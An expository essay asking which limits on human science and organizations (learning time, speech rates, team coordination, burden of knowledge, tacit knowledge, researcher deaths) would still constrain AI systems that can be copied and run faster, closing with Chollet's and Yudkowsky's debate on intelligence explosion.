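# Whether the limits on human science and organizations also bind AI systems that can be copied and run faster

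## The question and the four sources of a bottleneck

Human research is limited by the pace of the people who do it. A scientist studies for many years before contributing anything new, shares findings through speech and text, and eventually retires or dies without writing down everything they know how to do. Universities, companies and journals exist partly to work around these limits, but large groups must also spend effort keeping their members informed. Such a limit is a *bottleneck* when it holds back overall progress even though everything else improves.

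Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, seem to escape some of these limits. An operator can copy one about as easily as any other large file, and faster hardware makes it work faster. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up science therefore depend on which human bottlenecks *transfer*, meaning that they still limit AI systems despite these advantages. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that bottlenecks keep self-improving systems from exponential progress.

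Suppose a company wants a thousand more experts in battery chemistry. It can hire and train people, which takes years, or start a thousand copies of a model that already does the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI progress beyond the human level, makes a similar comparison. It cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. With an artificial researcher, an operator could have some 20 times more copies running within hours if it diverted computers from other jobs, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

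They also estimate that getting 18 times more artificial researchers *at the same cost* would take a bit over a year, because effective compute (hardware and software gains combined) grows about tenfold a year. That seems too short. As they acknowledge, the tenfold figure includes growth in hardware spending. Without that growth, their remaining factors multiply to about 4.5 a year, which makes the wait nearly two years. That is still shorter than the time it takes to train a generation of chemists.

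The comparison assumes that an AI researcher is as good as a human one, and it covers only the thinking part of research, since someone still has to run the experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilizational harm, adds that an extra copy may lack an expert's judgment and experience, and that useful work may depend on local information, specialized tools and permissions. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of what they can do, and the company's thousand copies may not amount to a thousand more experts.

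### Weights, copies, context and agents

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) contrasts such files, which persist and can be copied exactly, with oral tradition, where knowledge soon vanishes if nobody repeats it and each retelling may alter it.

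A *copy*, or instance, is one running process of a model. It is more useful to count copies by conversation or task than by machine because, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can run across several pieces of hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also focuses on a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory rather than on the hardware. The two accounts disagree about what happens when a service switches models halfway through a conversation, but that hardly matters for counting workers.

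Copies of one model share weights, but each has its own *context*. The context is the text and data available to a copy while it works, including its instructions, the documents it has opened, and its earlier output. Other copies do not see this unless someone or something passes it on.

An *agent* is a copy that works with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. It reasons, calls a tool, waits for the result and adds it to its context, and it repeats this for tens or even thousands of steps, so the context keeps growing. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a 70-billion-weight model needs about 20 gigabytes of working memory for a context of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

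Those 20 gigabytes are also data, so an operator can copy them too. If an agent has spent three days on one battery problem, a copy of its weights has the same general training but none of the information about the problem, unless the operator copies the context as well. With both, the second agent can draw on the same three days of work. The operator can make a thousand such copies, which no human organization can do with an employee.

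From that moment the copies diverge. If one of them discovers that a supplier's electrolyte is contaminated, the discovery enters only that copy's context. It doesn't change the weights, which usually stay fixed after training. *Continual learning*, which would update the weights from experience during use without erasing older skills, is still an open problem, according to Genewein and colleagues. Copying passes on only what the model had already learned, so the copies need another way to share what they learn afterwards.

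### More copies, faster copies and shared learning

People discussing AI and science often treat three separate advantages as one: having more copies, running each copy faster, and passing what one copy has learned directly to the others. These depend on different mechanisms, and a system can have one without the others.

Running more copies increases *parallel labour*, the number of workers active at once. Current hardware is well suited to this. A chip has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but it can use one reading to serve many copies at once, which is called batching. Each additional copy therefore costs much less than the first, up to a point.

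Batching does not increase *serial speed*, the rate at which one worker completes steps that must happen in order. Ali and colleagues calculate the limit for a 70-billion-weight model on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds, so a single copy can produce at most 48 tokens a second, however many other copies share the reading. Very large batches slow every copy down. An operator with a fixed number of these chips must therefore choose between more copies and faster ones.

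Chips that keep the weights in memory on the processor raise the bound. Ali and colleagues collect published figures in which services running on ordinary graphics chips deliver roughly 30 to 200 tokens a second to a single user for models of about this size. In the same figures, the chip maker Cerebras reaches about 1,000 with Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, and claims over 4,400 with another model. Ali and colleagues did not measure these speeds themselves, and they warn that the figures come from incompatible test conditions, some of them set by the vendors.

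Faster output helps an agent only until something else becomes the slow part. In their model, the time for a whole task is the sum, over all its steps, of five terms:

time per step = reading the context + (tokens written × time per token) + waiting for the tool + queueing + overhead

A hypothetical AI agent writes 500 tokens at each step and then waits ten seconds for a software test. At 48 tokens a second, the step takes a little over 20 seconds. At 1,000 tokens a second, the writing takes half a second and the whole step takes 10.5 seconds. Writing about twenty times faster therefore cuts the total time by slightly less than half. Any further increase in writing speed would save at most half a second per step, because the agent would still have to wait for the test.

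For the battery company, a thousand copies could screen a thousand unrelated compounds in the time one copy takes to screen one. They would help much less with a forty-step derivation in which each line depends on the one before, and a single fast copy would do better. Growth models of research capture part of this with the *parallelization exponent* λ, the power to which they raise the number of researchers. When λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles progress.

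Direct sharing of what a copy has learned is the least settled of the three advantages. Genewein and colleagues describe several ways to do it. An operator can store all of one copy's inputs and outputs, then replay them to other copies or use them as training data. Copies with identical weights can also pool the small weight adjustments that each one's experience calls for. Computers have the raw capacity for such sharing. *Living Together* (2017) estimated that they exchange data around a hundred million times faster than people do.

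Moving data between copies does not ensure that they learn from it. Pooled adjustments have an effect only if somebody updates the weights, which does not happen in ordinary use. Replayed records may also be insufficient. Genewein and colleagues mention in passing that a learner that watches another agent's decisions can miss the causal information it needs to make such decisions itself. A copy may therefore fail to learn a task even from a perfect record of another copy doing it.

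### Griffiths's three limitations

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, has given the clearest account of what these advantages remove. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he identifies three limitations common to the problems that human minds have to solve, and argues that much of what people regard as intelligence is a way of coping with them.

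Because their time is limited, people have to learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would have been killed before learning to do so, and even a whole lifetime offers well under a million hours of experience. Human learners therefore need strong *inductive biases*, which are assumptions that favor some conclusions before the data can settle the matter. Machines can often do without such strong biases because they can learn from far more data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, about what a person would produce by talking without a break for 5,000 years.

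Each person also has only one brain, of fixed capacity. Griffiths attributes the human habit of breaking problems into parts and setting subgoals to this limit on computation. His example is the Rubik's cube. A large computation has shown that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and amount to a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using methods that fit into a short booklet and have stages such as finishing one side first.

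The last limitation is communication, since nobody can transfer the contents of one brain to another. Language, teaching and writing partly get around this, as do companies and scientific journals, which let a group accumulate more knowledge than any member could learn. The three limits also make each other worse. A short life would matter less if people inherited everything their predecessors learned, and a small brain would matter less if many brains could work as one, but both would require a transfer between brains that people can't make.

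Copying an AI system relaxes the limit on communication most directly, because it transfers everything in the weights, and the context too if the operator wishes, without loss. This in turn relaxes the limit on time, since every copy benefits from one long period of training, and retirement doesn't end its usefulness. Copying does much less to relax the limit on computation. Extra copies need extra hardware, and each still runs only as fast as its chips allow.

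Griffiths allows that the three limits can still bind machines in some settings. Data is scarce in particle physics and cosmology for any learner, and a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would face much the same problems as a person. He also argues that AI systems need language and teaching only if they have to consist of "encapsulated" agents, whose experience stays within each one. His article predates today's teams of AI agents. With frozen weights and separate contexts, these agents are fairly encapsulated, though much less than people are, and they commonly pass findings to each other as written text. Griffiths argues about which kinds of problem call for which kinds of mind but offers no experiment to test his argument, so he doesn't show how much the remaining separation hinders these agents. His university page still lists the same three limits, now as the contrast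 between human minds and modern AI systems.

### Where a bottleneck comes from

Knowing what causes a human bottleneck helps us judge whether it would also limit AI systems. There are four possible sources, and the battery company could face all of them.

1. **Human biology.** A senior chemist retires, and nobody can move her thirty years of experience into a successor.
2. **Information divided among separate agents.** One team learns that an electrolyte is contaminated while another team goes on ordering it.
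3. **The order of steps that the problem demands.** A new cell has to go through months of charging and discharging before the result can guide the next design.
4. **Other people and their rules.** An aviation regulator takes a year to approve the battery for use in aircraft.

Only biological limits disappear by definition, since a model has no lifespan and its operator can save and restore it. Similar limits may still take their place. An agent can run out of room in its context, much as a person loses track of a long argument. Such a limit depends on the particular design, so finding out whether it binds requires examining the system.

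Information can be divided among AI systems as well as among people. Two copies that have read different documents each know things the other doesn't, just as two colleagues would, although the copies may be able to catch up more easily. Genewein and colleagues expect larger groups of AI systems to need more orchestration, but they leave open how fast that need grows.

Higher serial speed shortens the thinking between steps but not the time spent waiting for physical processes. The physical world runs in real time, as Genewein and colleagues put it, and faster computers reduce the wait only where a simulation is accurate enough to replace the experiment. In those cases, months of testing may shrink to hours. A step that seemed essential to the problem may therefore turn out to have been necessary only because researchers lacked a better method.

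Rules are the hardest to predict, because the people who make them can respond to AI. A regulator might use AI to review applications faster, but accidents or public opposition might also lead to deliberate slowdowns. Genewein and colleagues list such slowdowns among the possible brakes on AI progress, and note that economic and political pressures could override them.

Most real bottlenecks have several sources, and the test is most useful for these. For example, a newly hired engineer starts slowly. Part of the delay is biological, because she has to study the general principles and no one can copy them into her. Part comes from divided information, such as which machine in this plant gives false readings. Part may come from the work itself, if she has to see a full production cycle before she can judge one, and part from a rule that she must hold a licence before signing off on a design.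 A copied model already has the general principles in its weights. It still has to find out about the machine, and it may have to wait out the production cycle. Whether it can sign off on a design depends on whoever issues the licence.

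## Measurements of human communication, teams and lost knowledge

A chemist who discovers that an electrolyte is contaminated has to tell her colleagues in words, which convey information slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured the rate at which speakers convey information in 17 languages, including Basque, Thai and Vietnamese. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary by the French national research organization CNRS, ten native speakers of each language read aloud 15 short texts about everyday situations. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information per syllable.

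A syllable carries one *bit* of information if it settles a choice between two equally likely candidates, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates. The 17 languages ranged from 5 bits a syllable (32 candidates) to 8 bits (256 candidates). Speakers of languages with more information per syllable, such as Vietnamese, say fewer syllables per second than Spanish speakers do, so every language came out at roughly 39 bits a second. That rate takes almost eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, and about five at 8 bits each.

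Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated a much lower rate, about 10 bits a second, for human behavior in general. They asked how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, and counted only the differences that matter to the task. For typing, that means counting which keys are pressed but not how hard, because force doesn't change the text. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

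Feats of perception and memory give similar rates. One record holder inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. He identified one of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements in that time, a rate of 12 bits a second. A memory champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards at about 18 bits a second, and another memorized random binary digits at about 5 bits a second.

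The gap between 39 and 10 bits a second comes mainly from how the two groups treated predictability. Coupé and colleagues estimated how well a listener can guess a syllable from the one before it. A listener who has followed the whole conversation can guess much better, so their figure includes some information that the listener already has. Zheng and Meister applied one bit per character to English narration at 160 words a minute and got 13 bits a second, a third of Coupé and colleagues' figure. They add that Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate is lower than 39.

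One bit per character is an estimate, but its error is probably modest. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of an English text. Their guesses implied about 1.4 bits a character, or 1.22 in the trials where people guessed best, which would put the typist at 12 to 14 bits a second. Rates vary more between activities. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, so "5 to 50" would describe their evidence better than "10". Either figure is a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion bits a second that they estimate the senses take in.

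These rates have a narrow meaning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains the 10 bits as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. The figure doesn't measure how much goes on in the brain, and activities without a correct outcome, such as dancing or dreaming, have no rate under this definition.

Blindfolded solvers spend about as long taking in a cube as turning it, which suggests that the limit also isn't only how fast people can speak or move their fingers. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a direct link between a brain and a computer would still carry only about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well. Existing implants are too slow to test this. One that decodes intended handwriting manages about 1.5 bits a second. If the prediction is right, a better channel between two people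 would remove only part of the delay, because each would still think at the same pace.

A person who learned day and night for a hundred years at about 10 bits a second would take in less than 4 gigabytes. She could not pass it on any faster than she took it in. Teachers do much better in practice because they don't transmit everything they have experienced. A formula that takes ten seconds to write down can save a student years of trial and error. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how useful a conversation is, and the rates matter most for knowledge that nobody has yet found a short way to express.

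International research groups probably communicate more slowly still, because many scientists speak only a second language at work. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compares native and second-language speakers reading the same texts in English, French and Spanish. Second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the same text, so they conveyed substantially less information per second.

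### Links in a growing team

Slow conversation takes up a lot of time when many people have to keep each other informed. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One of his reasons, as the encyclopedia article *Brooks's law* explains, is that newcomers first have to learn about the work their colleagues have already done, and somebody on the project has to teach them. Another is that some tasks are hard to divide, such as Brooks's example of pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women take part.

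His best-known reason is a matter of counting. Each of *n* people can talk to *n* − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is

links = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Ten people have 45 possible links between pairs and a hundred people have 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times the links. According to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a programmers' glossary, the gain from dividing work among programmers grows in proportion to their number, but the effort of coordinating and merging that work grows with the square of their number.

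Suppose that each programmer works 40 hours a week, and that each pair spends half an hour of combined time a week coordinating. Ten programmers then lose 22.5 of their 400 hours. Eighty lose 1,580 of their 3,200 hours, which leaves 1,620 for programming. A hundred have only 1,525 left, so adding the last twenty people reduces the total time spent programming. With 161 programmers, coordination takes up all their working hours.

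No organization works this way, because most pairs of employees have no reason to talk. Suppose the hundred programmers form ten teams of ten, and each team has a leader who also talks to the other nine leaders. Each team has 45 links and the leaders have another 45 among themselves, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. Coordination now takes about 250 of the 4,000 hours. A strict chain of command, in which people talk only to their direct superior and subordinates, needs 99 links, one for each person except the head.

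The drawback is that news from a member of one team to a member of another now has to pass through two leaders, and each of them shortens it. If the first leader doesn't know that the other team uses the same electrolyte, she may leave out the contamination. Hierarchy works best when the work divides into parts that need little from each other, because the leaders then have little to pass on. It works badly when any member might discover an important detail that any other member might need.

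Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification". He based it on his experience of large projects and on arithmetic. The link count is the maximum number of pairs who might need to talk, not a measurement of how many do, and the half hour in the example is invented. The argument does establish that a group cannot keep growing and keep everyone in direct contact with everyone else.

### Longer training and narrower expertise

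Newcomers have to learn their field as well as the state of their project. The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that the amount they must learn keeps growing, because every discovery adds something that later researchers need to know before they can go further. He called this the *burden of knowledge*. In his model, the amount a person has to learn is the breadth of her expertise times the depth of the field. If the depth doubles, she must either study longer to learn twice as much or cover half the breadth.

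Experts with narrow knowledge need each other. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the architecture with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to a history of the invention that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

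To see whether this is a general trend, Jones analyzed 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next. The patent records contain no birth dates, so Jones looked inventors up on a public website and found about 56,000 of them. Among those who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. He warns that the inventors he found were not a random sample.

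Jones attributes inventors' later start to education rather than to first inventions being harder and taking longer. He checked this indirectly and found that the time between one invention and the next did not lengthen over the period. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he concluded that innovators are productive over a narrowing span of their lives, which reduces their total output unless something else compensates.

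Jones compared fields at one point in time, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors were less likely to change fields. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Surprisingly, people made their first invention at about the same age, 29, in 31 of the 36 categories, including nuclear technology and furniture.

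Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If nuclear technology demanded ten more years of study than furniture and paid no better, few people would enter it. The length of training therefore stays much the same across fields, and people in deeper fields specialize more. Over time, all fields become deeper together, so people can no longer avoid longer training by choosing a different field. In his model, a growing population also enlarges the market for inventions, which makes more education worthwhile.

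Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined nearly 20 million papers. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and 2000. Team papers also received more citations than single-author papers, and this advantage grew over time.

Specialization is only one possible reason teams have grown. A drug trial needs chemists, doctors and statisticians working at the same time, and it would need several people even if one person knew everything. Expensive shared instruments also bring more people into a project, and looser customs about authorship add more names to a paper. The trend in team size is therefore weaker evidence for a human limit on learning than later starts and narrower careers are together. Even the later starts could partly reflect competition for jobs, which pushes people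 to collect more qualifications than the work requires.

The burden may not have to grow, because although knowledge accumulates, people also find shorter ways to teach it, and some of it becomes useless. A student today can learn calculus without reading Newton. The forum essay *against the burden of knowledge* points out that the burden must have increased over several decades to explain why research spending and productivity growth diverged during that time. A heavy but constant burden would keep research slow but would not slow it further.

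### Falling output per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the most widely cited evidence that research has become slower. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. In the United States, the number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while economic growth has not accelerated, so research productivity has halved about every 13 years. The study also found declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine, and it is the source of the eighteenfold rise in the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law.

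Forecasters use this decline as an input, so its cause matters. Each new generation of chips has smaller parts, and making a part a few dozen atoms wide takes more precise machines than making one a thousand times wider, whoever the engineer is. Economists call the general pattern *fishing out*, meaning that researchers make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones. The burden of knowledge, by contrast, comes from how slowly people learn, so a chip engineer who could absorb the whole field in an afternoon would not face it.

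Output per researcher can't be used to distinguish a rising burden of knowledge from fishing out, because both slow growth in much the same way in Jones's equations. The inventors' careers help somewhat, since fishing out alone gives people no obvious reason to specialize more. But they don't settle the question, because technological opportunity also affects the return to education in his model, and both processes could be happening at once.

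A third possible cause is duplication. If twenty times as many people work on the same problems, some of them will find the same things, and each will appear less productive even if the problems are no harder and training takes no longer. Jones's model has a separate term for this duplication. Average productivity therefore depends on how hard the problems are, how long people take to learn, and how much large groups duplicate work, and Bloom and colleagues don't try to estimate how much each contributes.

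### When a researcher dies

Deaths offer a cleaner test because they remove one person at a time usually unrelated to the state of the research. In *Team-specific capital and innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records for US inventors from 1996 to 2012 to compare people whose co-inventor died early with similar inventors whose collaborators lived. The 2015 draft drew on 4,714 deaths.

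Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by the citations each later received, were down 15 percent. Jaravel and colleagues found that close-knit teams accounted for the effect. They ruled out disruption to the whole company and the loss of a mentor or useful contacts as the main causes. An interrupted project probably doesn't explain an eight-year decline either, since it would delay a survivor for only a year or two.

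The survivors still had their own skills and could read everything their partner had published. They had lost the working relationship and whatever the partner knew but had not passed on. Two people who have worked together for years know which of the other's hunches to trust and what they can leave unsaid. A survivor has to build that understanding again with a new partner, even one with the same qualifications. The study measures the two losses together, so it can't show how much of the 15 percent was knowledge that perfect notes would have saved.

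The death of a very prominent scientist can have the opposite effect on people who never worked with her. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this using 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify the small subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived.

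After the scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In the working-paper version, articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 percent on average. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised that the new contributors came mostly from other fields, rather than being the dead scientist's rivals within the subfield. The newcomers built on different earlier literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

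The prospect of challenging a leading scientist seems to have been enough to keep these outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that such scientists, while alive, used their influence over grants and journals to keep competitors out. After the scientist's death, close collaborators could still keep a field closed. Fewer newcomers entered where these collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. There is weaker evidence that fewer newcomers also entered tight-knit fields and those built around a narrow set of techniques.

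The evidence for Planck's remark, taken literally, is weak. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do. Their own result concerns ordinary research within a settled framework, and they caution against applying it to pure mathematics, where teams are much smaller, or to particle physics, where they are much larger. The newcomers also presumably gave up other work to enter the subfield, so more activity there doesn't show that science as a whole gained.

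The two studies imply that deaths in research destroy some knowledge that exists nowhere else and also remove some resistance to new people and ideas. We can't add these effects together because one study follows inventors who lost a partner, the other follows subfields that lost a leader, and they use different units of measurement.

### Building a laser from published papers

A colleague's death would do less damage if scientists could write down everything they knew. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case where scientists had written down what they believed was enough to build a TEA laser, a powerful carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory built the first one in the late 1960s and published the design in 1970, and other laboratories soon tried to make their own.

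In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported on his interviews with scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser. Nobody had built a working laser from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one working, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Talking to someone who knew the theory but hadn't built the device was not enough.

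One of the missing details, which Collins later described, was that the wire connecting a capacitor to one of the laser's electrodes had to be short. Scientists who had copied the layout of a working machine got this right without knowing that it mattered. Those who followed the circuit diagram could easily get it wrong, because the diagram didn't show how far apart to put the parts.

Such skill is *tacit knowledge*, which its holder uses but has not put into words. The wire is a mild case, since anyone could write down its length once somebody noticed that it mattered. Other details went unmentioned because the people who knew them took them for granted. Scientists also left some details out of their papers on purpose, because their laboratories were competing. Some answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins studied only a handful of laboratories and one device,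 so his work gives no estimate of how often published methods fail. It does show that a reader can fully understand a paper and still lack something its writers had.

### Skills that disappear from small populations

A whole society can lose knowledge that passes only from person to person. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose everyone in a population of *N* people tries to learn a skill, such as making a barbed spear, from the best practitioner. Most end up less skilled than their teacher. A few do better, by luck or by a useful mistake, and the best of these teaches the next generation.

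Let α be the amount by which a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β the spread of the results around that typical outcome. With a particular bell-like distribution of outcomes, the average skill changes in each generation by

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many people try, because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten. The skill improves if the gain is larger and decays if the loss is. The population at which they balance is

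*N** = e<sup>(α/β − 0.577)</sup>

For a skill with α seven times as large as β, it takes about 616 people to prevent a decline, and if α is eight times β, it takes about 1,670. Making the skill slightly harder to copy multiplies the necessary population by 2.7. When a population shrinks below the threshold for a complicated skill, the skill decays only until it is simple enough for the remaining people to maintain.

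Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians lived there, with a much smaller set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeological finds suggest that their ancestors made bone tools and caught fish for thousands of years after the separation, and then stopped. Henrich argues that once the islanders could no longer learn from mainlanders, there were too few of them to keep up the more difficult skills.

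Vaesen, Collard, Cosgrove and colleagues (2016), in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, rejected both the model and the evidence for it. The model links population to skill only if learners can identify the best practitioner in the population and learn from that person, which Vaesen and colleagues consider implausible. If children learn mostly from their parents, they don't benefit from an expert spear maker elsewhere on the island, and adding more families doesn't give them better teachers.

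They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the predictions. Comparisons of hunter-gatherer groups have tended to find that people make more elaborate tools where the risk of going hungry is higher, whatever the size of the group. Studies of other societies have found a link with population size. Among ten Pacific island populations, Kline and Boyd (2010) found that larger populations had more fishing tools, and more complex ones. Samples this small leave plenty of room for disagreement.

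The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmania's simple toolkit may have been adequate for its environment. People may stop fishing because they forget how or because they find food that takes less effort to get. Tasmania alone can't show which explanation is right, because its population, isolation and environment all differed from the mainland's.

The mechanism has better support than the case that made it famous. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they could learn from each other how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at keeping the net design from deteriorating. This confirms that group size can matter when people can see who does best, but the experiment didn't measure how often real societies met that condition.

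### Where these limits come from

These findings fit fairly well under the four sources of a bottleneck (human biology, divided information, the problem itself, and other people and their rules), although several fit under more than one.

| Finding | Main source | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| People speak and act at 5 to 50 bits a second | Biology | None obvious |
| Possible links grow with the square of team size | Divided information | The problem, if its parts depend heavily on each other |
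| Inventors start later and specialize more | Biology | Other people, through demands for qualifications |
| Teams grow larger | Biology, through specialization | The problem, if it needs many hands or costly instruments |
| Output per researcher falls | Undetermined | Biology, the problem, and duplicated effort |
| Inventors produce less after a partner dies | Biology | Divided information |
| Outsiders enter after a leading scientist dies | Other people | Biology, because only a death ended the deterrence |
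| Laboratories cannot build a laser from papers | Divided information | Other people, when rivals withhold details |
| Small populations lose difficult skills | Biology, if Henrich is right | The environment, if his critics are |

Slow speech and a large number of links both make meetings long, but they have different remedies. If people could talk a hundred times faster, each of the 4,950 links would take a hundredth of the time, and a much larger team could stay coordinated. But the number of links would not change, so a large enough team would still fail to coordinate. Even perfect communicators would have to decide what to tell whom, since the chemist can't know in advance which colleagues will need to hear about the electrolyte.

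Training is mostly a biological limit, because people learn slowly and cannot inherit what their teachers know. If every inventor could start at 20 with complete knowledge of the field, the later starts that Jones found would disappear, and so would much of the specialization. The size of atoms would still limit how small the parts of a chip can be. If the decline in chip research productivity that Bloom found comes mainly from the difficulty of making ever smaller parts, most of it would remain. If it comes mainly from the burden of knowledge, most of it would disappear.

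The laser shows that biology only partly explains tacit knowledge. People do have trouble describing what their hands have learned, but anyone standing next to the machine could see how long the wire was. The writers left the length out of their papers because they didn't know which facts a distant reader would need. Any two parties who know different things and have to choose what to pass on can make the same mistake.

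The effects of researchers' deaths are similarly mixed. If researchers lived forever, the inventors in the study by Jaravel and colleagues would have kept their partners and the 15 percent. But the outsiders in the study by Azoulay and colleagues would have kept waiting, because the people they were reluctant to challenge would never have left.

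## Arguments from copying, speed and shared goals

Researchers today study longer, work in larger teams and spend more on each advance than their predecessors. François Chollet expects AI systems to face similar difficulties. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he rejected the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better successor, which would build a better one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence.

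Chollet's main evidence was science, which already improves itself in much this way. Physicists' discoveries made computers and the internet possible, and scientists use both to make more discoveries. In a later interview (*François Chollet*, AI Podcast), he said that science consumes exponentially more resources while making only linear progress. The number of scientists and engineers keeps multiplying, but each decade adds about as much important knowledge as the last.

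Counts of papers and patents rise exponentially, but Chollet dismisses them because they mostly reflect how many people work in science. He relies instead on a study by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. As Chollet summarizes it, significance per year stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine.

He blames the shrinking supply of easy discoveries, the growing burden of knowledge, the effort of keeping researchers informed, and the rising cost of experiments. Removing one of these bottlenecks exposes another, much as air resistance increases when a vehicle accelerates.

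Chollet also thinks that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because people expect that pace. If investment fell, some fairly easy discoveries would be left over, and somebody would step in to make them. If he is right, this explanation weakens his case, because linear progress then depends partly on how much people choose to invest. That makes it poor evidence about what would happen if the supply of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold.

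He calls this an intuition, not a proof, and he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process. He claims only that the speedup won't reinforce itself without limit. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to accelerate science with AI, which is consistent with that claim.

### Which of Chollet's brakes are human

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite being full of feedback loops and bottlenecks, and that people find ways around a bottleneck when it starts to cause problems.

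Chollet and Yudkowsky may both be right, each by his own measure. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years, but if experts judge a discovery by how much it improves on what came before, they will rate each decade's discoveries about equally. By either measure, the research workforce had to keep multiplying to sustain the pace. The disagreement is then about whether AI can enlarge that workforce much faster than schools and universities can, and how much a larger workforce would achieve.

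Yudkowsky blames much of the slowness on the barrier between human brains that Griffiths described. His example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. The crowd lost despite having thousands of times as much brain tissue. But this was one game, and a crowd choosing a single move has little opportunity to divide up the work, which is how large research groups gain most.

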